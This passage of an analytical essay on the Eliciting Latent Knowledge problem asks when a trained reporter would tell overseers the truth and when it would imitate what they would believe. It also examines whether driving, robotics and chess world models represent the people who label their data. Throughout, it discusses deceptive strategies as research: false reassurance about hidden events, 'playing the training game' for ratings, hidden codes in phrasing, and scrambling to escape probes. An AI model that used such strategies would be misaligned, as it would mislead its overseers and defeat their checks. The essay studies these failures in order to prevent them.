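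The size of the translator's task also depends on the questions. "Is anyone hurt?" has one correct answer if the labelers and the reporter agree on what counts as an injury, but "What happened at the junction?" has thousands of true answers, and a helpful one mentions the collision and leaves out the colour of the truck. One reader of Hubinger's post pointed out that choosing among true answers requires knowing what the person asking cares about, so even an honest reporter needs a model of people to answer open questions. Christiano replied that a reporter could learn closed questions first and then use them to judge which of two longer answers was better. He also suggested penalising only answers that were clearly worse than an alternative, so that an honest reporter wouldn't have to guess a person's exact wording.

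### Finding the right viewer

The human simulator needs to find the part of the world model that predicts people and give it the right input. This is easy to imagine in Christiano's example, because the answers that people enter into the training set are events in the world that the model predicts. A driving model that represents a street contains no such event, so the human simulator would have to set up an imaginary viewer, show them the predicted clip and work out their answer.

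The reporter would also have to keep the rest of the latent state from the simulated viewer. If it gave the viewer everything the world model represents, the viewer would know about the collision behind the truck and answer "someone hurt". That is the direct translator's answer, and the reporter would in effect be reusing the world model's knowledge of language to translate. On correctly labeled clips, a viewer who knows everything gives the same answers as one who sees only the clip, so the labels don't force the reporter to restrict what the viewer knows. But the world model may already have this restriction built in. To predict pedestrians well, it has to account for what each of them can see, and its machinery for predicting people may accept only a limited view as input.

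Adapting a model of people in general to these particular labelers adds less to the human simulator's relative complexity than one might expect. If the labelers don't count grazes as injuries, both reporters have to learn that rule. If the labelers miss collisions because they get only four seconds per clip, the simulator has to learn this only if it shows in the labels, which it doesn't in a training set without mistakes. A reporter could end training as a simulator of a typical viewer and still give false reassurance about the truck clip.

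The table shows how the comparison changes under different assumptions. Only the first row uses Christiano's figures, and the others are hypothetical.

| Assumption | Direct translator adds | Human simulator adds | Shorter reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's figures | 10,000 bits | 1,000 bits | Simulator, by 9,000 |
| The simulator needs 3,000 more bits to set up a viewer who sees only the clip | 10,000 | 4,000 | Simulator, by 6,000 |
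| The translator reuses the world model's word meanings | 800 | 1,000 | Translator, by 200 |
| Both of these changes | 800 | 4,000 | Translator, by 3,200 |

With these numbers, counting the work of setting up the viewer narrows the gap but doesn't close it, while counting the translator's reuse of language reverses it. If the world model doesn't predict people at all, the simulator has to learn to do so itself. Christiano argues in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021) that the simulator could still be simpler than the translator in that case.

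### Gradient descent and simplicity

A simplicity prior compares finished solutions by length, whereas gradient descent moves step by step from a set of starting weights. Christiano connected the two by treating gradient descent as a search for weights that fit the data while staying close to their starting values, with a penalty proportional to the squared distance. This is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on the starting weights. A reporter's "length" then measures how far training has to move the weights, which need not match the length of a program that does the same job.

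The total penalty for changing a network's weights depends on how the penalty is calculated. Suppose a computation requires weight changes that add up to 1. Under a squared penalty, changing one weight by 1 gives a penalty of 1, but changing four weights by 0.25 each gives only 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. A squared penalty is therefore lower when the computation is spread over more weights. If the penalty is the absolute size of each change, the total is 1 in both cases. Hubinger notes that neither penalty describes real networks well.

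*Understanding the two head strategy* simplifies further by treating training as drawing networks at random until one fits the labels, though it acknowledges that this is not an airtight stand-in for gradient descent. This leaves out how training reaches a solution. A direct translator could improve a word at a time, since linking "hurt" to a collision in the latent state would immediately lower the loss on some clips. A human simulator might need several parts in place before it gave any useful answer, such as a model of the viewer, a limit on what the viewer sees, and a way to read the viewer's reply. Gradient descent could then find the translator first even if the simulator were shorter. But if the latent state already held something close to a viewer's verdict on the clip, training could find the simulator in a single step. Christiano said that he wasn't committed to the simplicity prior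 being a good one.

For a particular world model, a researcher could replace the prior with a measurement. Using the code-length method of Voita and Titov, she would train one probe on what actually happened in simulated clips and another of the same kind on what annotators said happened, then compare how many bits each set of labels took to send. The clips would have to include many where the annotators were wrong, or the two sets of labels would be nearly identical. The result would apply only to the probe and world model she tested.

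The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues assumes both indifference and that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. The second assumption removes most of the translation between the AI's terms and human ones, and therefore much of the work that the reuse argument depends on.

### Is honest answering the natural outcome?

Christiano wrote in 2021 that, in his experience, many researchers who were optimistic about alignment expected sufficiently capable models to generalise by honestly reporting what they believe. The intuition is that "answer the question as well as you can" is a simple rule that accounts for all the correct labels, and that a system that uses a fact to do its job should also be able to state it. But "say what the annotator would say" is just as short in English. Both instructions are short because the reader already understands the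 words, while the reuse argument is about how much must be added to a reporter to give it that understanding. Hubinger's suggestion that a translator could reuse the world model's knowledge of language is a better reason for optimism, since it identifies what the translator would not have to learn separately.

Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), argues that sufficiently capable models will have detailed models of their reviewers. She imagines a company that trains a single model on a wide range of tasks, using human ratings as rewards, until it can do scientific research on its own. The model trains largely by working with people, and the ratings reveal what raters notice, what they care about and which biases they have. It can read what people have written about machine learning, and it needs to understand how systems like itself work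 because the company wants it to do machine-learning research. Cotra argues that withholding all this information would destroy much of the model's economic value. She compares the model to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect grading, and expects it to understand its position better than the student does.

If she is right, the premises that the world model predicts people and what they say will hold for the most capable general systems. Her reasons apply much less to a model trained only on road footage, which gets no ratings from people and doesn't need training on text about them. Her scenario also goes beyond a human simulator, which need not represent its own training, because the model in it deliberately acts to get good ratings. She calls this "playing the training game".

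Cotra doubts that the biases of gradient descent will make models honest. She considers it "dangerous and brittle" to assume that deep learning will be powerful enough to transform the world yet will favour honest behaviour when another strategy reliably earns more reward. Her argument is strongest where reviewers make mistakes that a model can exploit. If the company removed every such opportunity, she says, honesty and playing the training game would earn the same reward, and it would be unclear which one the model would learn. She suspects that it would still learn to play the training game, but does not defend that view in her essay.

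## When the human simulator is expensive, and when it wins anyway

If a world model has learned only from road footage, it may contain no model of the annotators, so a human simulator would have to learn one from their labels. The simulator needs the annotators' concepts, such as "cyclist" and "hurt", and must also learn how they draw inferences and turn beliefs into labels. The direct translator can skip the inference because the world model has already inferred what happened, so the translator only has to find each concept in the latent state.

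Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a penalty for complexity to the reporter's training:

L_total(r) = L(r) + λ · C(r)

L(r) is the average loss on the labels, as before, C(r) measures the reporter's complexity, and λ sets the weight of the complexity penalty. The two reporters fit correct labels equally well, so training favours the one with the lower C. C could be the sum of the reporter's squared weights, though they expect any reasonable measure to have the same weakness. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues doesn't rule out such a penalty, because the theorem covers training that depends only on a system's behaviour, whereas C depends on the reporter's internals.

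Christiano and colleagues also consider training a reporter on only one question, such as which places contain diamonds. The translator then needs just a few concepts, whereas they expect the simulator to need the person's whole model of the world to answer even one question well. That seems doubtful for questions about visible things. A reporter that detected collisions in the picture would match the annotators on almost every driving clip while modeling very little about people, and it would still miss the collision behind the truck. The simulator has to be complex only if the labels cover many kinds of question or depend on inferences that a simple detector can't copy.

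### A fixed cost against a growing one

The translator can become more complex as the machine's model grows, while the simulator's complexity depends on the person's model of the world and stays the same. Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that answers questions about how many people are in a room. If the world model represents rigid bodies, the translator has to describe people in terms of rigid bodies. If it represents molecules, the translator also has to specify how molecules make up bodies, and atoms and fields each add a further level of description. Suppose each of these four levels adds 20,000 bits to the translator and the person's model takes 50,000. The translator is then shorter for a world model of rigid bodies or molecules, and the simulator is shorter for one of atoms or fields.

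Christiano and colleagues don't find the example very realistic, and note that it can't continue forever because the physical world has finite complexity. But they think translation is plausibly already complex for existing neural networks, whose inner workings look complicated.

They work out a more precise version in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The world model tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each large block, and infer objects from how the numbers change, such as a five-cell object that moves diagonally. The translator must store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The simulator stores the rules people expect objects to follow, and the rule "moves diagonally" is the same length whether the object has five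 cells or a million. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is shorter. This assumes that the patterns have no short description, which would be false of a large pattern that repeats a small one.

### The map from the machine's concepts to the person's

Christiano had made the same argument in more general terms before the 2021 report. Write s′ for a sequence of events as the world model represents it, P′ for the world model's beliefs, and O′(s′) for the clip it would expect from s′. An honest answer needs a map, c, that turns s′ into a sequence of events in the person's terms:

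IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The world model uses the clip ω to infer what probably happened, c translates the result into the person's concepts, and Answer puts it into words. c may have to group thousands of small moving parts into "a bicycle", or sort plants into categories that the world model doesn't use.

The human simulator avoids c by going through the clip. It takes the world model's s′, generates the clip that s′ would produce, and computes what a person would infer from that clip:

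c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

For the truck clip, c gives "a car hits the cyclist", while c* gives "the cyclist rides on" with a small probability of something worse. The two agree whenever the pictures aren't misleading. The indirect map c* requires only P, the person's beliefs about what tends to happen, and O, their beliefs about how it looks on camera. It needs no account of how the machine's concepts relate to the person's.

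*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, notes from a week's work with Christiano that the 2021 report superseded, applies this to a larger board. A person sees only the number of live cells in each 10⁷ by 10⁷ square, and sorts regions into still life, which doesn't change, and "soup", which keeps changing. A thick wall of still life protects something valuable. An adversary then turns part of the wall into soup that regulates its own cell count, so it looks like still life in every frame. A reporter that used c would examine the cells and answer "soup", but one that used c* would answer that the wall was intact.

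The notes argue that a system that answers people's questions accurately has to learn both its own world model, to make predictions, and the person's world model, to interpret the questions, so c* adds only a few instructions for running one after the other. But interpreting the questions doesn't require the person's whole model. A direct translator has to know what the person means by "soup", but not how often she expects soup to spread or settle. Those expectations belong to P, which the simulator has to learn. The comparison therefore depends on whether P and O take fewer bits than c.

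Christiano thought they plausibly would. People may have formed their picture of the world by looking for simple models that predict ordinary events well, so a learner that prefers simple models should find something like P easily, especially if it can check the result against its own model of the same world. He saw no comparable reason for c to be simple. The two-headed repair might offset some of c's complexity, because c and the machine's model together largely determine the person's model, but he doubted it would offset enough. He didn't consider the argument solid, and one of his hopes was that c would turn out to be simple.

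The argument applies even if nothing else in the world model's training requires it to predict people. A model trained only on weather maps could end up with a human simulator if it learned enough from the labels about how forecasters read the maps.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) assumes that c is linear, so that each of the person's concepts is a weighted sum of features inside a large AI model. The paper finds that the ambiguity disappears if the cases the person understands correctly are varied enough, because a linear map is fully determined by its values on enough independent examples.

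When a world model contains a model of its overseer, correctly labeled examples can fail to be varied enough to rule out a human simulator. Suppose that a driving model's latent state has one number for whether someone is hurt and another for whether a viewer would think so. The two numbers are equal on every correctly labeled clip, so a linear reporter could fit the labels by reading either one, and reading the second would make it a human simulator. If the latent state lacks the second number, a linear reporter is much less likely to become a human simulator, because a weighted sum usually can't carry out a viewer's inference.

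### Four combinations

The cases in the table differ in whether the world model contains an overseer model and in how complex translation is. The table uses Christiano's figures from the previous section for simple translation and for a simulator that can reuse an overseer model. The other figures are hypothetical. Without an overseer model, the simulator needs another 50,000 bits to specify the person's concepts, inference and wording.

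| | Translation is simple: 10,000 bits | Translation is complex: 200,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer model present: simulator adds 1,000 bits | Simulator is shorter by 9,000 | Simulator is shorter by 199,000 |
| Overseer model absent: simulator adds 51,000 bits | Translator is shorter by 41,000 | Simulator is shorter by 149,000 |

The translator is shorter only if the overseer model is absent and translation is simple. Keeping knowledge of people out of a world model would therefore change the outcome only in the left-hand column. In the right-hand column, translation adds more length than building a model of a person from scratch. With other figures, the translator could also be shorter in the top-left cell, for instance if it reused the world model's knowledge of what words mean.

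Christiano and colleagues focus on the case in which the reporter builds its own model of people. They reason that if a method only stops the reporter from reusing an existing model of the overseer, the reporter could still build one, whereas a method that handles a simulator built from scratch should also handle one that reuses an existing model. This focus makes sense because they want a method that works in the worst case. An engineer with one particular driving model has an easier task, since she only needs to know which of the four combinations she has.

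An overseer model might even count against the simulator in one respect. A translator is specific to one world model and would produce gibberish with almost any other, whereas a human simulator works with any world model that represents the clip in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising reporters that work with many world models, which in effect rewards the translator for how much it reveals about its own world model. A bad reporter could avoid the penalty by memorising the expected world model and giving nonsensical answers with any other. This takes few bits if the world model has a short description, like a few physical laws applied repeatedly, but a model that predicts people also has to specify a great deal of human psychology, so memorising it takes more bits. Christiano and colleagues still doubt that the penalty would work, because the simulator specifies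 the human part of the world model as well as the translator does, and takes fewer bits.

### Penalising computing time

A translator that takes many bits to describe could still be quick to run. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising the computation a reporter does for each question. The human simulator has to reason from the clip to an explanation every time, while the translator reads results the world model has already computed.

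Reading them off takes longer in a larger world model, however. With 10¹³ variables, they suggest, almost any question might require looking at a great many of them. Suppose the translator reads one variable in every thousand, which takes 10¹⁰ steps. The person's model has 10⁸ variables. On an easy clip, the simulator finds an explanation after ten passes over that model, which takes 10⁹ steps, so it is ten times faster than the translator. On a clip that needs 100,000 passes, the simulator takes 10¹³ steps, and the translator is a thousand times faster.

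The penalty therefore favours the translator if the training set includes questions that people answer correctly only after a lot of inference. Suppose annotators given a day with the truck clip could reconstruct the collision from shadows and a reflection in a shop window. The simulator would have to repeat that reconstruction, while the translator could read the paths of the cyclist and the car. Questions that nobody can answer, such as what an encrypted message contains, don't help because both reporters fail on them.

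Christiano and colleagues found this approach more hopeful than the ones they had considered before, because they couldn't rule out a dataset that would give the translator a large enough advantage. The translator would also have to be a better way of saving time than any other change to the simulator. An overseer model makes this harder, because if the world model already computes what a viewer would conclude from the clip, the simulator can read off that conclusion as easily as the translator reads off the facts.

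One way to make the simulator use more computation is to compare its answers across many inputs. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the SmartVault's plan includes a step that looks harmless, such as repeatedly accessing one memory location, but helps to corrupt the camera. After this step, the world model gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault really stops the robber, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who doesn't know what the step does would give each event a 1% chance.

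The human simulator takes its footage from the world model and its reasoning from the person. Whenever the diamond looks safe, it treats tampering and a real defence as equally likely explanations, so it reports tampering in about 25% of all cases, a real defence in another 25%, and almost never both. If the two events were independent, both would happen about 6% of the time. Someone who compared many answers could notice the discrepancy.

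A bad reporter could learn to adjust its answers until this pattern disappeared. To do so, it would need to find where the person's expectations are wrong, which would be slow if it had to run the full world model many times. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a model only twice the size of the person's could find most of the errors, with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to translate from a world model a trillion times larger.

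### When belief comes before fact

A world model computes the predicted clip after its other variables. The human simulator depends on the clip, but the translator needs only the earlier variables that describe the diamond. Christiano and colleagues propose penalising a reporter for its own computation and for all the computation that goes into the variables it reads. If the penalty left out the reporter's own computation, the reporter could avoid it by reading only the inputs and redoing the world model's work.

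Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond at minute 2 and leaves, and the screen rips at minute 9. Anyone who watches the whole clip will realise the diamond is gone. The direct translator can answer once the world model has computed minute 2, but the human simulator needs the computation through minute 9, so the penalty favours the translator.

In the counterexample, reading a very large world model takes a lot of computation, so a reporter can save some by reading gradually and stopping once it has enough evidence for an answer. It could stop at evidence that the diamond is safe, or at evidence that people will believe it is safe. When the labels are correct, both lead to the right answer, and the reporter sometimes finds the second kind of evidence earlier.

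A more careful robber might tamper with the camera at minute 1 so that it will show the diamond whatever happens, then take the diamond at minute 5 only if nobody can find out. At minute 1, the world model hasn't yet determined whether he will steal it, but it already contains enough information to predict what people will believe. A reporter that accepts either kind of evidence stops there and answers that the diamond is safe.

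An overseer model inside the scene makes this order more likely. The careful robber's decision depends on what the owner would notice, so a world model that predicts him well may have to compute the owner's belief before it can compute the theft. Similarly, suppose a fraudster throws himself against a car's bonnet to claim insurance money, but only if the dashcam footage will look convincing. To predict whether he jumps, a world model may compute a viewer's belief that he is hurt before it computes whether he is. A reporter that stops at the viewer's belief will then wrongly answer "someone hurt".

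A world model that represents only moving bodies doesn't compute a viewer's beliefs when it predicts the clip. The reporter might still infer those beliefs from the state of the camera, since a camera that always shows a diamond will obviously convince people that the diamond is there. Without an overseer model, it is therefore harder for the reporter to learn to report what a viewer would believe, but still possible.

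### What the prize contest added

In early 2022, ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited strategies that would work even if all the known difficulties occurred together. Translation could be arbitrarily complex and slow, inference in the person's model could be easy, and the person's mistaken belief could be predictable before the truth. The world model could be huge and still have a short description. The person also had AI assistants to run experiments and check arguments, so the simulator had to model a much more capable overseer than an unaided annotator. ARC assumed these assistants had a limited computing budget, which limits how much computation they can add to the simulator's task.

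The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. Many of its counterexamples are simulators with an addition that defeats the proposal and takes little extra computation. For example, one such reporter earns a reward for varied answers by using the latent state as a random seed. If a person who saw the clip would think one explanation 60% likely and another 40% likely, the reporter uses some digits of the latent state to choose between them with those probabilities.

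This reporter beats the translator only if the plain simulator was already much simpler and faster, as the center acknowledges. With the table's figures, a random choice that took 500 bits would bring the simulator's total to 51,500 without an overseer model. The translator would still win if translation were simple. So the same reward might be useless for one world model and harmless for another.

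Some contestants proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI with a task, such as guessing the world model's internal numbers. Random choices help the second AI much less. But a reporter can hide information in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions that no observation settles, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. Removing variation in phrasing and checking answers for consistency make such codes harder to use. The center gave prizes to proposals that did this well, because defeating them required a further pessimistic assumption about how easily a reporter can encode information in a plausible story.

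Other proposals would identify a simulator by how easily it could be adapted to predict human behaviour in general. The center's counterexample is a scrambled simulator, which gives the same answers but is very hard to adapt to anything else. If scrambling adds little complexity, the scrambled simulator is still simpler than the translator. It might also escape the probes that researchers use to look for overseer models. There is no obvious reason for training to produce one, though, unless the test for simulators is part of the training objective.

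Restricting what the reporter can read has a similar weakness. Predicting what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer variables than working out what is true, as when the robber has already tampered with the camera. If researchers gave many reporters different random selections of variables, some selections might be enough for translation but not for simulation. But if simulation needs far fewer variables than translation, almost every selection that allows translation will also allow simulation.

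One prize-winning strategy starts from a world model so simple that translation is easier than simulation. Engineers train a direct translator on it, then make the world model slightly more complex, update the translator, and repeat. Suppose each update takes 500 bits, while switching to simulation takes 51,000. The reporter then remains a translator, even after the translator's total length passes 51,000 bits. If the world model acquired a model of the overseer along the way, the switch would take only 1,000 bits by Christiano's figure, which is still more than one update.

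The center's counterexample is a world model that develops a second, quite different way of making predictions, perhaps by tracking whole objects as well as individual cells. At first the new method might contribute only a little to each prediction, but the reporter needs an entirely new translation to read it. If the translation takes 200,000 bits, adding a human simulator for the new part is simpler. The reporter would then answer honestly about some situations and simulate people in others, depending on which method the world model uses.

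In another group of proposals, engineers would train a model on the judgments of overseers H(1), H(2) and so on, each more careful than the last, and hope that it would generalise to the truth. The model might instead learn to simulate an overseer somewhat better than any in the training set, who would still miss some kinds of tampering. If every label carries its overseer's number, the model has to learn how judgments change with the number. The center worries that it would learn how the labeling process produces the judgments, and give bad answers for a number that the process could never produce.

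*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* applies a related method to language models. It trains a model with oversight of varying quality, then conditions it on an "ideal" evaluator at deployment. The method relies on the model's latent knowledge of what such an evaluator would want, so the model must already represent evaluators well. The center's worry applies here too, because no ideal evaluator supplied training judgments.

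## Driving, robotics and game-playing models

Whether a human simulator would be easy to build on a world model depends partly on what the model has learned about people. Developers publish little about this. They describe the training data and measure how realistic the video looks, so readers usually have to infer what the model knows about people from what it is trained to predict.

### Road footage

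Wayve, a British self-driving company, has built three versions of a driving world model called GAIA. *GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023) turns video, text and the car's actions into one sequence of tokens and is trained to predict the next token, much as a language model is. Its successor, *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025), was trained on about 25 million two-second recordings from the UK, the US and Germany.

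Engineers can tell GAIA-2 where to put other road users by giving it a 3D box for each one, with a location, orientation, size and category. The boxes don't include what a person wants or has seen. But Russell and colleagues withheld each kind of input 80% of the time during training, so GAIA-2 usually had to predict how people would move without boxes, and some knowledge of how people behave helps with that.

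In one demonstration, Russell and colleagues steered the car into oncoming traffic, and an oncoming vehicle in the generated video swerved to avoid it. GAIA-2 may represent a driver who wants to avoid a crash, or it may only have learned that vehicles on a collision course tend to turn aside. A scene with a blocked view, like that of the pedestrian and the parked van, would help to distinguish these possibilities, but they don't report such a test. They measured how closely the generated images and motion match real footage, and whether road users appear where the boxes place them.

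James (2025), in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, reported that GAIA-3 is meant for evaluating driving systems. According to EVMagz, it has 15 billion parameters and learned from about ten times as much data as the previous version, covering more continents, vehicle types and weather. The extra data gives it many more pedestrians to learn from, but modeling pedestrians is different from modeling an annotator who watches a clip.

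Other driving models predict less than GAIA does. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes OccWorld as predicting which parts of 3D space will be occupied and how the car will move. Such a model only needs to represent people as moving volumes.

Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates virtual environments from text prompts (Bloomberg, *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout*, 2026). Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, and Waymo then trained it further to produce the camera and lidar (laser-scanner) readings that its cars would record. Varied video might show people reacting to accidents or talking about what they have just seen, which road footage rarely shows. Waymo's examples are mostly unusual scenes, such as a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian in a T. rex costume. The announcement includes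 no test of whether the model represents anyone's goals, beliefs or judgments.

Stanford HAI's policy brief *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use. A benchmark that scored only a model's video output would miss most of what matters for such use.

### What pedestrians do and what viewers think they want

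Research on pedestrians shows how much a person's behaviour can differ from an observer's judgment of it. *PIE* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues, 2019) uses more than six hours of driving footage that the team filmed in downtown Toronto, with a clip of about three seconds for each of 1,842 pedestrians. Each clip stopped shortly before the pedestrian might cross. Viewers watched it once, with an arrow marking the pedestrian, and answered the question "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" on a five-point scale. Five people in a lab rated every clip and ten online workers rated each one, giving 27,630 answers in total. Rasouli and colleagues averaged the 15 answers for each clip and rounded the result to yes or no.

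| Viewers' judgment | Crossed in front of the car | Did not cross | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to cross | 512 | 898 | 1,410 |
| Does not want to cross | 2 | 430 | 432 |

If we used the viewers' judgment to predict whether each of the 1,842 pedestrians would cross, we would be right for 942 of them, or 51%. We would be right 72% of the time if we always predicted that nobody crosses. York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* page has slightly different counts, but they also give 51%.

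Many of the 898 pedestrians probably did want to cross and waited for the car to pass, so the viewers weren't necessarily wrong about them. The viewers' judgments were also related to behaviour. Only 2 of the 514 people who crossed had been judged not to want to, compared with about 120 if the judgments had been unrelated to behaviour.

Rasouli and colleagues did not ask the pedestrians what they wanted, because they considered interviewing people on the street infeasible. They relied instead on agreement among the viewers, which was high, with a consistency score of 0.97 out of 1 in the lab and 0.93 online. But viewers who see the same three seconds can make the same mistake. Labels like these reward a human simulator wherever its answers differ from the direct translator's, and the dataset has no record of the pedestrians' wishes that could show where they differ.

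Rasouli and colleagues also trained a network to predict the viewers' judgment from half a second of video, and it was right 79% of the time. This is weak evidence that the network learned much about the viewers, because they judged that 77% of the pedestrians wanted to cross. If the test samples had the same mix, always answering "yes" would be right 77% of the time and would match the network's F1 score of 0.87, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true cases found. The mix may have been different, since the researchers could cut several samples from one pedestrian's track.

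Giving the network's estimate of intention to a second network that predicted the pedestrian's path reduced the error over 1.5 seconds from 636 to 611, or about 4%. When the second network also had a prediction of the car's speed, the estimate reduced the error by only about 2%. A model that predicts motion over such a short time therefore gains little accuracy by representing intention, let alone a viewer's opinion of it. Intention might matter more over longer periods, when a waiting pedestrian has time to step out.

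### Player skill in a chess model

Games offer clearer evidence that a model can learn about a person from actions alone. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models to predict the next character in the written moves of 16 million games between people. The models weren't given the rules, a picture of the board or any information about the players.

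Karvonen then trained linear probes on the activations of the larger, 16-layer model. The probes identified what stood on each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for probes on a model with random weights. To test whether the model also represented the players, he trained a probe to classify White's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, as below 1550 or above 2050, using positions between turns 25 and 35. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the random model.

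This test was easier than it sounds because it left out the middle of the rating range, where most of the players were. When Karvonen used a probe to predict the rating itself, its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on a random model. Training the model therefore helped less than the yes-or-no result suggests.

He also checked whether the model uses the information. He averaged the model's internal numbers separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, then took the difference between the two averages. Subtracting this difference while the model played reduced its win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%. Adding it raised the win rate only slightly, to 72.3%. But in games that began with 20 random moves, adding it raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%.

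This is probably because the model predicts more bad moves after a run of bad moves. The skill probe classified 99.4% of the games with random openings as low-skill, even though no weak player had made those opening moves. So the model may represent how good the play has been so far, which helps it predict the next move but is much less than a model of someone's mind. The averages could also include other differences between strong and weak players' games, such as the positions they tend to reach.

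### Drivers and robot operators

The same pressure should apply to a world model that predicts human driving. If some drivers in the training data brake early and others brake late, the model can predict better by estimating which kind is driving. GAIA-2 has a version of this problem when training withholds the car's own speed and steering, because it then has to predict how the car will move.

How much a robot's world model gains from modeling the human operator depends on whether it receives the operator's actions or has to predict them. V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, learned from internet-scale video. According to *V-JEPA 2* (2025), its developers then trained a version for robot arms on 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a dataset in which people steered the arms by remote control. This version receives each action and predicts its result, so modeling the operator's skill would help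 it little.

NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, a family of models for video, sound, language and action, can predict video from given actions or predict both the video and the actions. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports a version trained on Droid to choose a robot's actions. This version has to predict what the operators did, as Karvonen's model had to predict what the players did, so an estimate of the operators' skill would probably help it. A researcher could use Karvonen's method to test whether it makes such an estimate, by labeling the recordings with each operator's experience and training a probe to read that label from the model's activations.

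Even a positive result would fall far short of showing that a model represents its overseers. Both chess players can see the whole board, so predicting their moves never requires representing what a player can't see. Drivers, however, often miss things. Suppose a car's side camera records a cyclist whom the driver hasn't noticed, and the driver starts to turn across the cyclist's path. Only a model that represents what the driver has seen would expect the turn. GAIA-2 was trained on footage from five or six cameras around each car, so its data could include such cases. A world model that learned to predict them would have something closer to a model of an annotator, since it would have to work out what someone concludes from a partial view.

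### Knowledge that comes with language

Most of these models also take in language, and how they do so affects how much they could represent about an annotator. GAIA-2 uses CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with captions. During training, GAIA-2 receives CLIP's numerical summary of the video frames, which an engineer can later replace with CLIP's summary of a written prompt. Russell and colleagues use these prompts to request scenery such as mountains or a coast. CLIP may encode something about how people describe accidents, but GAIA-2 receives only a summary of one scene and none of CLIP's weights.

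V-JEPA 2 needs no knowledge of language itself, because its developers attached a language model to it and trained the combination to answer questions about videos. The language model, which is in effect a reporter, starts with a great deal of knowledge about people and word meanings. This makes both the human simulator and the direct translator easier to learn, even if the world model has no such knowledge. An engineer who examined only V-JEPA 2 would therefore underestimate how easily training could produce either reporter.

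Cosmos 3 combines a reasoner that processes text and video with a generator that produces video, sound and actions. For the two released sizes, NVIDIA started both parts from the weights of Qwen3-VL, which had already been trained on text and images. Both parts therefore began with whatever Qwen3-VL had learned about human judgment. The reasoner probably kept more of it than the generator, which was then trained on 767 million images and 347.7 million video clips.

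NVIDIA also trained the reasoner on people's judgments. People watched about 1,000 generated videos and answered "yes", "no" or "unclear" to questions such as whether the motion was plausible. The reasoner learned to predict their 13,500 answers, as well as ratings from 1 to 5 of how well another 3,400 videos obeyed the laws of physics. Of all the models in this section, Cosmos 3 comes closest to having a model of particular labelers.

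These labels can't show whether the reasoner would copy an annotator who lacked information, though. The annotators judged whether a generated video looked right, and no real street existed beyond what the video showed. They had all the information they needed, so their judgments could be wrong only through carelessness or a poor grasp of physics.

NVIDIA also trained the reasoner on factual questions, including 3,400 about whether two marked vehicles would collide, using clips of dangerous turns made in the driving simulator CARLA. A simulator can label a collision that no viewer would notice, and such labels penalize a reporter that only predicts what viewers think. People wrote explanations of the driver's decisions for more than 10,000 real driving videos, and NVIDIA then had vision-language models label about 1.1 million more. Most of the explanations are therefore a model's account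 of why a person drove that way.

After this training, the larger Cosmos 3 model scored 79.3 on driving questions, compared with 40.7 for the Qwen3-VL model of the same size. Its score on general questions barely changed, from 72.8 to 73.7. The driving gain could come from better knowledge of roads or learning how people tend to answer questions about them, and the scores don't separate the two. To find out what the language weights contribute, a researcher could train two copies of the generator on the same footage, one starting from Qwen3-VL and the other from random weights, then use Voita and Titov's code-length method to measure how many bits it takes to encode annotators' mistakes from each.

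### The cyclist behind the truck, model by model

The table compares what the published evidence supports with what each model's training could plausibly teach it.

| Model | What the evidence supports | What training could also teach |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA-2 | Moving bodies | Road users' goals, and possibly what a driver has noticed |
| Waymo's world model | Moving bodies | Road users' goals, and a typical viewer if Genie 3's videos show enough of people's reactions |
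| V-JEPA 2 | Moving bodies | Goals, with knowledge of a typical viewer coming from the attached language model |
| Cosmos 3 | Training on particular labelers' judgments | A typical viewer, through Qwen3-VL, and the skill of robot operators |
| Karvonen's chess model | The quality of a player's moves | Nothing about onlookers, since the game records contain only moves |

None of this evidence bears on whether a model represents the source of its own training signal.

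GAIA-2 may not represent the collision behind the truck. It compresses each group of eight frames without reference to any others. When it extends a video as Russell and colleagues describe, it starts from three groups, which cover about one second, so a cyclist who has been hidden for two seconds appears in none of them. The groups that GAIA-2 generates can't help much, because training teaches it to imitate compressed versions of what the cameras show. If the cyclist has dropped out of the latent state, no reporter can recover the collision.

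An engineer could put the cyclist back by giving GAIA-2 a box behind the truck, and Waymo's engineers can likewise specify how other road users behave. The engineer using GAIA-2 could put the cyclist and the other car on paths that meet out of sight and use the clip to test a reporter, since she knows that she asked for a collision. But she wouldn't know whether the model had represented one. Russell and colleagues check the boxes against the objects visible in the generated video, so their check wouldn't cover a hidden collision.

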